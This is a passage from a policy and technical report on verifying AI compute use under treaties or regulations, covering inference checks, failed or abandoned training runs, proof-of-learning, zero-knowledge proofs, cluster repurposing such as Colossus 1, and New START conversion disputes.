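The recomputation also has to protect the operator's secrets. Under the design, the operator can recompute inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute inside one that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private contents.

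Another ICML design, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, relies on a structural difference between inference and training. Roughly, an operator can reproduce any one inference output from a fixed model, a fairly short input and a small amount of computation, whereas a large training run has to carry a huge, changing set of parameters from one step to the next. The paper argues that a data centre couldn't pass the design's checks while conducting such a run, even with an algorithm designed to evade them. Reinforcement learning rollouts from a fixed copy of a model might still pass if the parameter updates took place elsewhere. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues, inference-only rules may restrain reinforcement learning less than pretraining, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference.

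### What exists and what critics object to

Some of the components already work. Stock exchanges use network taps to record traffic, and Cankaya's software has reproduced a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model. Zero-knowledge proofs also work on real models but are slow. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens.

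The complete systems are still designs. The inventors of the gateway device expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. According to Cankaya's overview, nobody has yet made the traffic-cleaning part in the hard-wired form that a treaty would probably need. The ICML paper on unexplained information only outlines a plan for a prototype. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest kinds of network tap would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

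Even if the gateway worked, an operator could still train a model inside the data centre and keep it there until monitoring ended, because the gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving. Customers' prompts could also contain hidden messages, which the gateway isn't designed to remove.

*Notes on software-based compute-usage verification* questions whether anyone needs cryptographic proof of inference, since American and Chinese technicians could instead set up servers together in a place such as Greenland and load an agreed model. This might suit a new shared facility, but companies would be very unlikely to accept it for clusters that already serve their customers. The note also admits that very large amounts of inference might produce excellent training data. If so, even perfect proof that a cluster did only inference wouldn't show that it was harmless.

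Cankaya acknowledges a practical problem with his own system, which is that a re-run could fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would deter nobody. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, once tests had shown how often honest systems fail.

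### Evidence from customers

Until these systems exist, a verifier will have to rely more on ordinary business evidence. The number of tokens served is a good start, but the verifier also needs the size of the model to estimate how much compute those tokens took. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and owned the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, which is about 62 tokens per second for each chip. If the average model used 100 billion parameters per token, this work would take about 1% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That isn't suspicious, because Google also uses its chips for many other things, but it shows that the token count alone can't account for how the chips are used.

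Suppose the operator of the 50,000 H100s says they spent all 90 days serving a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token, at 10% utilisation. They should have processed about

(3.8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 96 trillion tokens.

If the operator can document only 30 trillion, about 74 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At 50% utilisation, those hours could supply 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which is above the threshold. The operator might reply that its service ran at below 10% utilisation, but the verifier can test this by running the same model on a few of the servers with a similar mix of requests.

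Customer invoices help because customers have their own copies, and the verifier can ask a random sample of customers to confirm the amounts. But the company doesn't invoice free users or its own agents, and an invoice for a flat monthly subscription doesn't show how many tokens the customer used. Invoices also don't show what the buyer does with the tokens, so a sister company could pay full price for a trillion tokens and then train on them.

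A service that answers people's questions in one region should be busier by day than at night, while rollouts and synthetic data for training can be generated at a constant rate. A steady load is still weak evidence of training, because customers in several time zones or agents working overnight can even out demand, and an honest company may save its less urgent jobs for quiet hours.

The verifier can at least calculate how much other work the operator could hide in those quiet hours. If demand falls by half for eight hours every night and the operator fills the gap with other work, that work gets a sixth of the cluster's time, or 18 million chip-hours in the example. At 50% utilisation, that would be about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a threshold of 10²⁶.

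## The claim that the training was research or a failed run

An operator can admit that its chips trained models but deny that any single run was large enough to declare. It might say, often truthfully, that the compute went into hundreds of small experiments, or into a big run that went wrong and produced nothing useful.

### How much compute goes to final runs

A final run is the training run that produces a model the company releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to final runs. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% and 12.3% over 12-month periods ending in 2025. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

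The Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock exchange. For the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated each released model's FLOP and converted it to dollars, where U is utilisation:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × U) × price per chip-hour

They compared each year's spending with the models released about three months later, because a company pays for training before it releases the result.

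Several inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's $5 billion total from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years in its accounts. If OpenAI spread them over four, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million.

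Final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Suppose OpenAI's final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%. Final runs would then have accounted for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the FLOP.

Even so, final runs took a minority of the money at each of the three companies, which differ greatly in size and business. The declared share can also shrink without concealment. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

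These are company-wide averages over a year, but a verifier usually asks about one cluster over a shorter period. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low end is 86 million chip-hours, or 80% of what the worked example's cluster of 50,000 H100s supplies in 90 days. So a company that spends a tenth of its yearly budget on final runs could still use most of such a cluster for a single final run for a whole quarter.

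### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known public dispute of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. The report said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside commentators reached far higher sums by counting all the hardware they thought DeepSeek had, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the company's figures.

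The declared figures for the run are at least consistent with each other. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Completing that much computation in the declared pretraining hours would require about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary utilisation.

The declared cost of a training run and the cost of a company's hardware can both be accurate because they measure different things. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which could supply 17.9 million chip-hours in a year. The run used 16% of that. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $61 million, eleven times the declared figure, even if the company owned no others. The difference includes everything else the company did with its hardware. It isn't evidence of a hidden run, but the declaration of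 one run can't show what those other uses were.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also object to the $5.6 million figure because it leaves out the training of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning. They would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the finished system.

### What the terms mean

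Operators use words like "experiment" loosely, so a rule needs to define them. The definitions below depend on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, usually with whatever else the developer needs to resume training.

| Term | Meaning | Usual fate of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A run that tests an idea, often on a small model | The developer discards them |
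| Scaling test | A series of runs of increasing size, to predict how a larger model will perform | The developer discards them |
| Rehearsal run | A trial of a planned large run, to find problems in its code, data or settings | The developer discards them or continues from them |
| Abandoned run | A run that the developer stops early and doesn't resume | Checkpoints often survive |
| Restarted run | A run that stops and then continues from a checkpoint | They carry over into the finished model |

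Epoch AI calls rehearsals "derisking runs". A run has failed if the developer abandons it or can't use the finished model. A restarted run hasn't failed, although the developer has to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint.

### Intention, outcome or reuse

A rule could use at least three tests for whether a training run counts. Under an intention test, a run counts if the operator set out to make a model for use. Under an outcome test, it counts if it produced a usable model. Under a reuse test, the run's compute counts toward every set of parameters derived from it, including its own checkpoints, and toward any model trained on data the run produced.

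Three hypothetical cases, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, show how far apart these are:

- An operator plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stops it at 80% and keeps the weights (the model's parameters).
- A run fails at 6 × 10²⁵. A year later, the operator starts a new model from its last checkpoint and adds 5 × 10²⁵.
- An operator does a thousand separate runs of 2 × 10²³ each.

| Case | Intention | Outcome | Reuse |
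|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 80% | Over the threshold | Depends on who judges the model | Over, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Failed run seeds a new model | Two attempts, each under | Only the new run counts, so under | Over, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| A thousand small runs | Under | Under | Under, unless they share parameters or data |

The intention test's one advantage is that it works before a run begins, when there is nothing else to examine. After that, it relies on documents the operator wrote about itself. The outcome test is worse, because the operator can withhold a good model and call it useless.

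Reuse is the best of these tests because it depends on what happened to the files. It also works when a developer presents one large run as several unrelated runs, a trick described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Each part has to start from the parameters of the one before, so the compute for all the parts counts toward one total, whatever the operator calls them.

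A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), outlines how hardware could apply the test automatically. A secure processor attached to each chip would issue a "receipt" for each intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. The verifier could trace a model's receipts back to the random numbers it started from and add up the computation. Data from outside the cluster would get its own entry in the log. These are designs for new hardware, so for now the verifier would have to trace a model's descent through ordinary records.

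The reuse test has weaknesses too. An operator can't prove that it deleted every copy of a checkpoint, and reuse may happen years later at another site. The test also doesn't account for what people learn from a run. An operator that tries a thousand settings and picks the best one passes on at most 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), which is negligible next to a model's parameters but might save a great deal of compute in the next run.

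Some rules deliberately leave out such learning. The EU has an exclusion for exploratory research, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes strict limits on training, wouldn't count trials that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". That wording is hard to apply when software does the judging, as in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), where AI agents search for better training methods. A reuse test applies the same way whether a person or software discarded the trial.

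### Should failed runs count?

The best reason to count every failed run is that the operator decides which runs have failed. If failed runs are left out of the total, operators have an incentive to report more failures. A partly trained model may also be quite capable. Casper and colleagues similarly want discarded branches of training included, because leaving them out would let developers hide much of their work. Counting everything is also easier for the verifier, who could add up the chips' computation without asking what became of each run.

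On the other hand, thresholds use compute as a rough measure of what a model can do, and a run that contributes nothing to a model doesn't make it more capable. If failed runs counted, a developer with faulty hardware could cross the threshold with a weaker model than a competitor that stayed below it. Counting them might also discourage caution. If a developer sees worrying behaviour 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a run, and starting again would add that compute to the new model's total, the developer has a reason to patch the old model instead. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research will always be something of a grey area, because companies don't isolate it from product development.

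A rule could avoid much of this conflict by separating the duty to declare a run from the duty to count its compute toward a model. When a run above some lower size starts, perhaps a tenth of the threshold, the operator would declare it, and would later report how it ended. The run's compute would count toward another model only if that model reused something from the run. This fits well with the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend, which would describe each activity, its purpose and how its total was calculated.

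The reuse test would also settle the earlier example, in which an abandoned run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP decided whether the main model was over the threshold. If the main model started from scratch and used none of the abandoned run's data, its total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the operator had nothing to declare. If it started from a checkpoint a third of the way through the abandoned run, the 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used up to that checkpoint also counts, which brings the total to 10.5 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold.

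### What a real failure leaves behind

Large training runs generate many records when they go wrong. One of the fullest public examples comes from OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 A100 chips in late 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the removal of more than 100 machines over two months. They also estimate more than 70 automatic restarts.

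The model's loss also sometimes rose sharply instead of falling. The engineers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Meta released the engineers' day-to-day logbook, as it announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The reference page *OPT-175B* gives the logbook's length as 114 pages and calculates that the job ran for only 52% to 59% of the training period. A verifier who counted only the FLOP needed to train the finished model would have needed the logbook to explain nearly half of the cluster's time.

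Later runs had frequent faults but lost much less time. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of them, yet the model was training more than 90% of the time. The same paper cites a ByteDance system that detected over 38,000 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips and still spent 97% of the time training. People also interrupt runs on purpose, for example to change the settings or reallocate resources (*MoFa*, 2025).

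Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give a newer record from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, listing the causes of several hundred interruptions on about 32,000 chips. Memory faults were the most common cause, at 23%. The job lost only 3% to 5% of its time. At 100,000 chips, however, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which would leave only 44% of the time for training under ordinary methods. Their new method, which restarts just the affected part of the job, raises this to 80%.

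Figures like these let a verifier check the scale of a claim. Meta's two failure rates suggest that 50,000 chips would be interrupted every 36 to 100 minutes, assuming eight chips to a server. If each interruption took up 10 minutes, the operator in the worked example would lose 9 to 25 of its 90 days. Hardware faults alone therefore wouldn't account for the 32 days it has to explain. The operator should also be able to produce a log of roughly 1,300 to 3,600 interruptions.

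If the operator says instead that it abandoned a run because the model wasn't learning, the verifier should look for these records:

- **Loss curves.** They should show the problem and when it began. An operator could easily invent a curve, so it needs support from other records.
- **Checkpoints.** The verifier can test whether a saved model really has the loss on the curve. This is harder to fake, but an operator could ruin a good model by adding noise to its parameters, so the verifier also needs the checkpoints from before the failure.
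- **Hardware fault records.** Repair requests and replacement parts are useful because the supplier has copies.
- **Logbooks and messages.** Engineers usually argue about a failing run for days before they give up on it. Many people writing at different times are hard to imitate afterwards.

Job records should also separate work that failed after using the chips from work that never started, because only the former can explain missing chip-hours. The agents' project mentioned above labels trials that crashed separately from those that failed before using any chip time. Its totals include failed trials but omit preparatory work, so even careful researchers may not have a complete account of their compute.

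Large runs can finish without serious failures. DeepSeek says that it had no irrecoverable jumps in loss while training V3 and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. A verifier shouldn't accept a claim that a run failed just because failures are common. But honest operators sometimes lose records, and the rules have to allow for that.

### Repeating part of the training

Records are more convincing if the verifier can reproduce them. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a developer save checkpoints throughout a run, along with the data and settings used between them. The verifier picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from one to the next, and compares the result with what the developer saved. Because hardware can introduce small random differences, the verifier has to accept a near match. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) measures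 the error relative to how far the parameters moved. In simplified form, this is

error = ‖W′ − W₂‖ ÷ ‖W₂ − W₁‖,

where W₁ and W₂ are the developer's two checkpoints and W′ is the verifier's attempt to reproduce the second.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) demonstrated ways to fake such a record with less compute than the training would take. Proof-of-learning was meant to make faking a record take as much compute as the training itself. The paper concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

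Baker and colleagues combine partial re-execution with extra conditions that are hard to meet with a false record. For claims about failed runs, the most useful condition is probably that every run start from verifiably random parameters. If the verifier supplies the random seed, an operator can't secretly start a new run from the parameters of a supposedly abandoned one. The verifier can also require that the training data be in random order, check that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent data, and look for sudden jumps in the parameters.

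Those jumps matter because an operator might join pieces of different runs. Random sampling would rarely select the segment containing the join, so the verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. An operator might also exaggerate how much compute its failures used, for instance by claiming to have repeated an experiment more often than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs and requiring operators to keep these rare.

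Repeating a whole training run can take a lot of compute, but verifiers can repeat a sample of it instead. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), each of five verifiers repeated about 5% of a run's 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% of the original training time. A single verifier would almost certainly catch an operator that faked a tenth of the stages. An operator that faked only 1% would gain very little, and one verifier would miss it about 60% of the time, while all five would miss it about 8% of the time.

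For a 58-day run on the worked example's whole cluster, 6.1% is about three and a half days on 50,000 chips. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed for each check but require more storage. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take 8.1 petabytes.

The conditions also don't suit every kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data during training, so the verifier can't fix a random order for it in advance. Baker and colleagues caution that few experiments have tested these defences and that someone may find new attacks.

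Faulty chips can also corrupt a calculation without any error message, and a re-run would then disagree with an honest record. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed six interruptions of its Llama 3 run on this and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, but some investigations took days. To find such machines, Meta built a form of training that gives identical checkpoints every time on healthy hardware. Verifiers would also want identical checkpoints, but Meta's version runs on only one server at a time.

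### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An operator could also offer a zero-knowledge proof that it trained a model as declared, but such proofs remain far too slow for large runs. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years.

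Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving only the result. The operator commits to a checkpoint, the verifier then chooses some text, and the operator proves what loss the model gets on it. They estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, by adding up separate measurements of the main operations. An operator could use this to show that an abandoned model was bad without revealing its weights. The proof couldn't show how much compute was used to train the model, or that nobody had deliberately damaged it.

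Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to prove the training itself. Before the run, the operator publishes fingerprints of its data, starting parameters and training procedure. During the run, it adds fingerprints of intermediate results, while independent devices record the traffic between servers. The verifier then picks steps at random for the operator to prove. Each proof carries a running total,

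F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t,

which must stay below a declared maximum. If the operator abandons the run, the last total shows how far it got.

They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like the largest Llama 3.1, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It also can't help with a run that has already ended, because the operator has to publish the first fingerprints before training starts.

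## The claim that a cluster changed its purpose

An operator may say that its declaration was correct when made, and that the cluster has since moved to other work. A change of "purpose" can mean at least four different changes, some much easier to reverse than others. The times below are rough.

| What changed | Example | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The operator stops training and starts serving a model | Hours or days, by loading other software |
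| Tenant | Another company rents the chips | The contract's notice period, or less if both sides agree |
| Owner | Another company buys the site | Months, because it takes another sale |
| Hardware | The owner replaces chips or slows the network | Days to months, depending on the work |

Only a hardware change affects what the cluster can do, so if the duty to declare depends on capability, the other three kinds of change don't affect it.

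A change of owner needn't affect a cluster's work. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in January 2026. xAI's chips could have kept running the same jobs the next day. A sale can still damage the evidence, because the new owner may truthfully say it doesn't have the previous owner's records. Rules should require the seller to hand them over.

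### Why the date matters

Suppose the verifier's 90 days in the worked example began on 1 April. The operator says its 50,000 H100s did small training runs until 10 May and only inference after that. At 50% utilisation, 40 days of training could have delivered at most 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. If the switch actually happened ten days later, on 20 May, the maximum is 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the operator could have completed a run it had to declare.

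Checking the cluster after the switch doesn't help much. A verifier who arrives in June and confirms that every chip is serving customers still doesn't know what the chips did in May. By then the operator could have finished a training run and copied the model elsewhere, or moved an unfinished run to another cluster and continued it from a checkpoint.

An operator can also choose the date of a change of use that suits it, because signing the contract, stopping the last training job, admitting the first customer and reaching full capacity may happen over several months. The verifier should assume that training continued until the latest date the evidence allows.

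When a cluster moves the other way, from inference to training, the deadline for updating the declaration matters. If the operator had 60 days to report the change, the example cluster could complete 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the report was due. A 30-day deadline would limit it to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a cluster three times as large would reach the threshold in about 16 days, so it seems safer to require advance notice.

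### Colossus 1

The SpaceX rentals are a good test of how much evidence a real change of purpose leaves. xAI built Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, as the original training site for its Grok models. *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), published on 6 May by SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, announced that Anthropic would get access to the cluster. Anthropic said it would use all of the site's capacity, over 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, and expected access within the month. Both companies said the chips would improve service for Claude subscribers, which means inference.

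SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), described a larger deal covering parts of Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity increased. Fortune (2026) put the total at roughly 325,000 chips. The Next Web reported that Google then agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029 and called them bridge capacity for its business service, Gemini Enterprise.

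These documents date the start of Anthropic's tenancy fairly well, but not the end of SpaceX's own training. Musk wrote that he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", but the post, which Willison reproduces, gives no date for the move. Meanwhile, a customer had complained that xAI was withdrawing a Grok model at less than two weeks' notice, and Willison asked whether xAI had been serving the model from Colossus 1. If so, at least part of the cluster was already doing inference, and that part changed tenants without changing its type of workload.

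#### Was the cluster unfit for training?

The press gave a technical reason for the change. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, says SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that the cluster has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. The article explains that in ordinary large-scale training, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Separate customer requests don't need this coordination.

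This is a believable reason for renting the cluster out, but the article's headline claim that the design "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far. An operator could avoid the mismatch by training on the H100s alone. At 40% utilisation, 150,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 days, and at xAI's reported 11% they would take 71 days. SpaceXAI's own announcement advertised the cluster for training.

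#### What the contracts add

Each party to a lease keeps a copy, as with an invoice, but the lease mostly shows who had the chips. Neither company's announcement limits Anthropic to inference, and Anthropic also trains its models on Nvidia hardware. SpaceX could truthfully say that it had stopped training at a site even if its tenant had started training there, so the verifier would have to ask the tenant the same questions.

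Contracts also change. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX reported that either side could give 90 days' notice of termination after an initial three months. Anthropic's October filing described amended agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Notice cannot be given until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. A verifier relying on the June terms would have had the wrong price and exit date, so it should ask both parties for every amendment.

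SpaceX described the arrangement as reversible, telling the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. The notice period would give a verifier some warning only if somebody had to pass the notice on, and the two companies could agree to waive the period.

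The May announcements mention no network refit and give no power readings from before and after the handover. A verifier would want information on both, because new cables or switches have delivery and installation dates, and a continuous power record could show when the pattern of work changed, even if it couldn't identify the work.

Converting a bitcoin mine to AI should leave clearer evidence, because the owner has to replace the mining chips with AI chips and usually install a much faster network. Training can't have started before the AI chips arrived. If an operator claims to have turned an AI site into a mine, the verifier should ask where the AI chips went.

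### The New START conversions

The United States and Russia had a long dispute about conversions of launchers and bombers, though nobody denied that the conversions had taken place. Their 2010 New START treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons.

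The US Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers this way, and the Navy sealed four Trident missile tubes on each of 14 submarines, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. In February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected in a statement carried by TASS, saying the United States had reached the limits partly by "unilaterally excluding" the 56 tubes and 41 bombers after converting them in a way that Russia couldn't confirm. The ministry repeated the complaint three years later, and The New Daily (2021) reported that it also covered four underground missile silos. The total of 101 launchers and bombers was about an eighth of the total limit.

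The United States replied that it was fully complying and stood by its conversion procedures, according to Worthy News' *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Implementation of Arms Control Treaty*.

The dispute over the silos was simpler. The United States called them "training silos" and left them out because they were replicas that couldn't launch a missile. Russia replied that the treaty had no category for training silos. The treaty did have a category for full-scale training launchers, so the question was whether these silos were full-scale, and an inspector could probably have answered it by looking at one.

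The submarine tubes were a harder case. The Navy had reportedly removed the equipment that ejects the missile and bolted the covers shut, but it could undo both steps. US officials argued that the treaty didn't require conversions to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes while it was in force. The treaty allowed a country to convert a tube by removing launch equipment, but the other side had to be able to confirm the result, with a demonstration if it was unclear. The treaty didn't settle what would happen if the demonstration failed to convince the other side.

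Russia therefore had a reasonable complaint even if the United States had followed a permitted procedure. The American answer also depended on inspections continuing. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026), ending the right to inspect the tubes.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this by listing acceptable conversions in advance, along with the measurements that would confirm each one. A cluster should keep its old status until the verifier has confirmed its conversion.

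A conversion doesn't have to be permanent if reversing it takes long enough compared with the time between inspections. If inspectors visit every 30 days, an operator that can switch to training overnight can train for nearly the whole month and switch back before they return. An operator that needs two weeks to undo a hardware change and two more to restore it has only two days left for training. If visits were unpredictable, it would risk being caught even in those two days.

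### Fixed sets of chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a hardware conversion that might meet this standard, developing an idea that Kulp and colleagues at RAND discussed earlier in 2024. The operator divides its chips into fixed sets of, for example, 128. Chips within a set keep their fast links, but each set has only a very slow connection to everything outside it. Each set can still run a large model and send out its answers, but the sets can't exchange enough data to train one model together efficiently.

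Inspectors would have to visit the site and monitor the connections, but they wouldn't need to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think the change would need only minor modifications to existing technology. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way for an exporting country to limit prohibited uses.

The 50,000 H100s would make about 390 such sets. At 50% utilisation, one set would take about 50 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. It would reach the lower US threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP, in 18 days, so fixed sets of this size wouldn't enforce a limit that low.

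#### How slow the connection has to be

The conversion rests on the assumption that training needs far more outside communication than inference does. For text, the difference is very large. A set of 128 H100s running the 200-billion-parameter model from the inference example at 10% utilisation would process about 32,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that requires a connection of roughly 1 megabit per second.

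To train the model across several sets, each set would hold a copy and regularly exchange its updates with the others. The time for one exchange is at least

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed.

At 16 bits per parameter, that takes 37 days at 1 megabit per second, 9 hours at 100 megabits, and just over 5 minutes at 10 gigabits. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, often within seconds, so any of these limits would slow it severely.

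Newer low-communication training algorithms can reduce exchanges of updates by as much as a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Developers have already used these algorithms to train models with about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised once every 38 minutes. With exchanges that rare, the 10-gigabit limit would hardly slow training of the larger model. The 100-megabit limit would still be a serious obstacle, though an operator could compress the updates or exchange them less often.

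The 1-megabit limit looks much more robust, since it would allow only two full exchanges in 90 days. But the operator would need a supervised way to load new models, and a service that handles images or video would need more bandwidth.

Kryś and colleagues note that the models trained over the internet performed worse than others of similar size, though the developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked. SpaceX has reportedly had difficulty linking its campuses, which also suggests that training over a distance is still hard. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres by early 2025, so a limit chosen for today's methods could become too loose within a few years. An agreement should therefore let the verifier lower it.

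Smaller sets of chips would also help, because the low-communication methods generally need a full copy of the model in each location. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 128 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could train a model of about 640 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s could train a model of only about 80 billion parameters, although they could barely fit a trillion-parameter model for serving if it used 8-bit numbers. An operator could partly get around this limit by storing some of the data in other memory, but that would slow training.

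Even a very slow connection lets text through, including synthetic data for a training run elsewhere, so the verifier would still need the checks on inference outputs.

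## How operators exploit unclear definitions

An operator can sometimes make a discrepancy disappear, even with accurate logs, by picking whichever label or boundary keeps the total below a threshold. This is gaming, whereas falsification means inventing, altering or deleting records. Complete and genuine records would expose falsification, but they wouldn't settle an argument over a label, because both sides would already agree on what the chips did.

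An operator can exploit an unclear definition and lie at the same time. If its internal plans describe a job as the next stage of its main model and its declaration describes the same job as exploratory research, the declaration is false. But operators often don't need to lie. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, and warns that a company could misclassify work without explicit deception. Managers under a limit only have to choose the label that suits them whenever a job's classification is in doubt.

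### Choosing a category that doesn't count

Suppose a rule has a declaration threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and excludes evaluations. An operator's counted work comes to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It spent another 1.5 × 10²⁵ having the model attempt difficult tasks, and it classifies all of this as evaluation because staff used the scores to track progress. But it also trained the model on the best attempts. If the work on these tasks counts, the total is 1.07 × 10²⁶ and the operator should have declared the run. The operator would probably lose this argument in the EU, which exempts only purely diagnostic work, but it would have a decent case under a rule that just said "evaluations".

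Operators can also exploit the label "research". The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily put it outside the Act.

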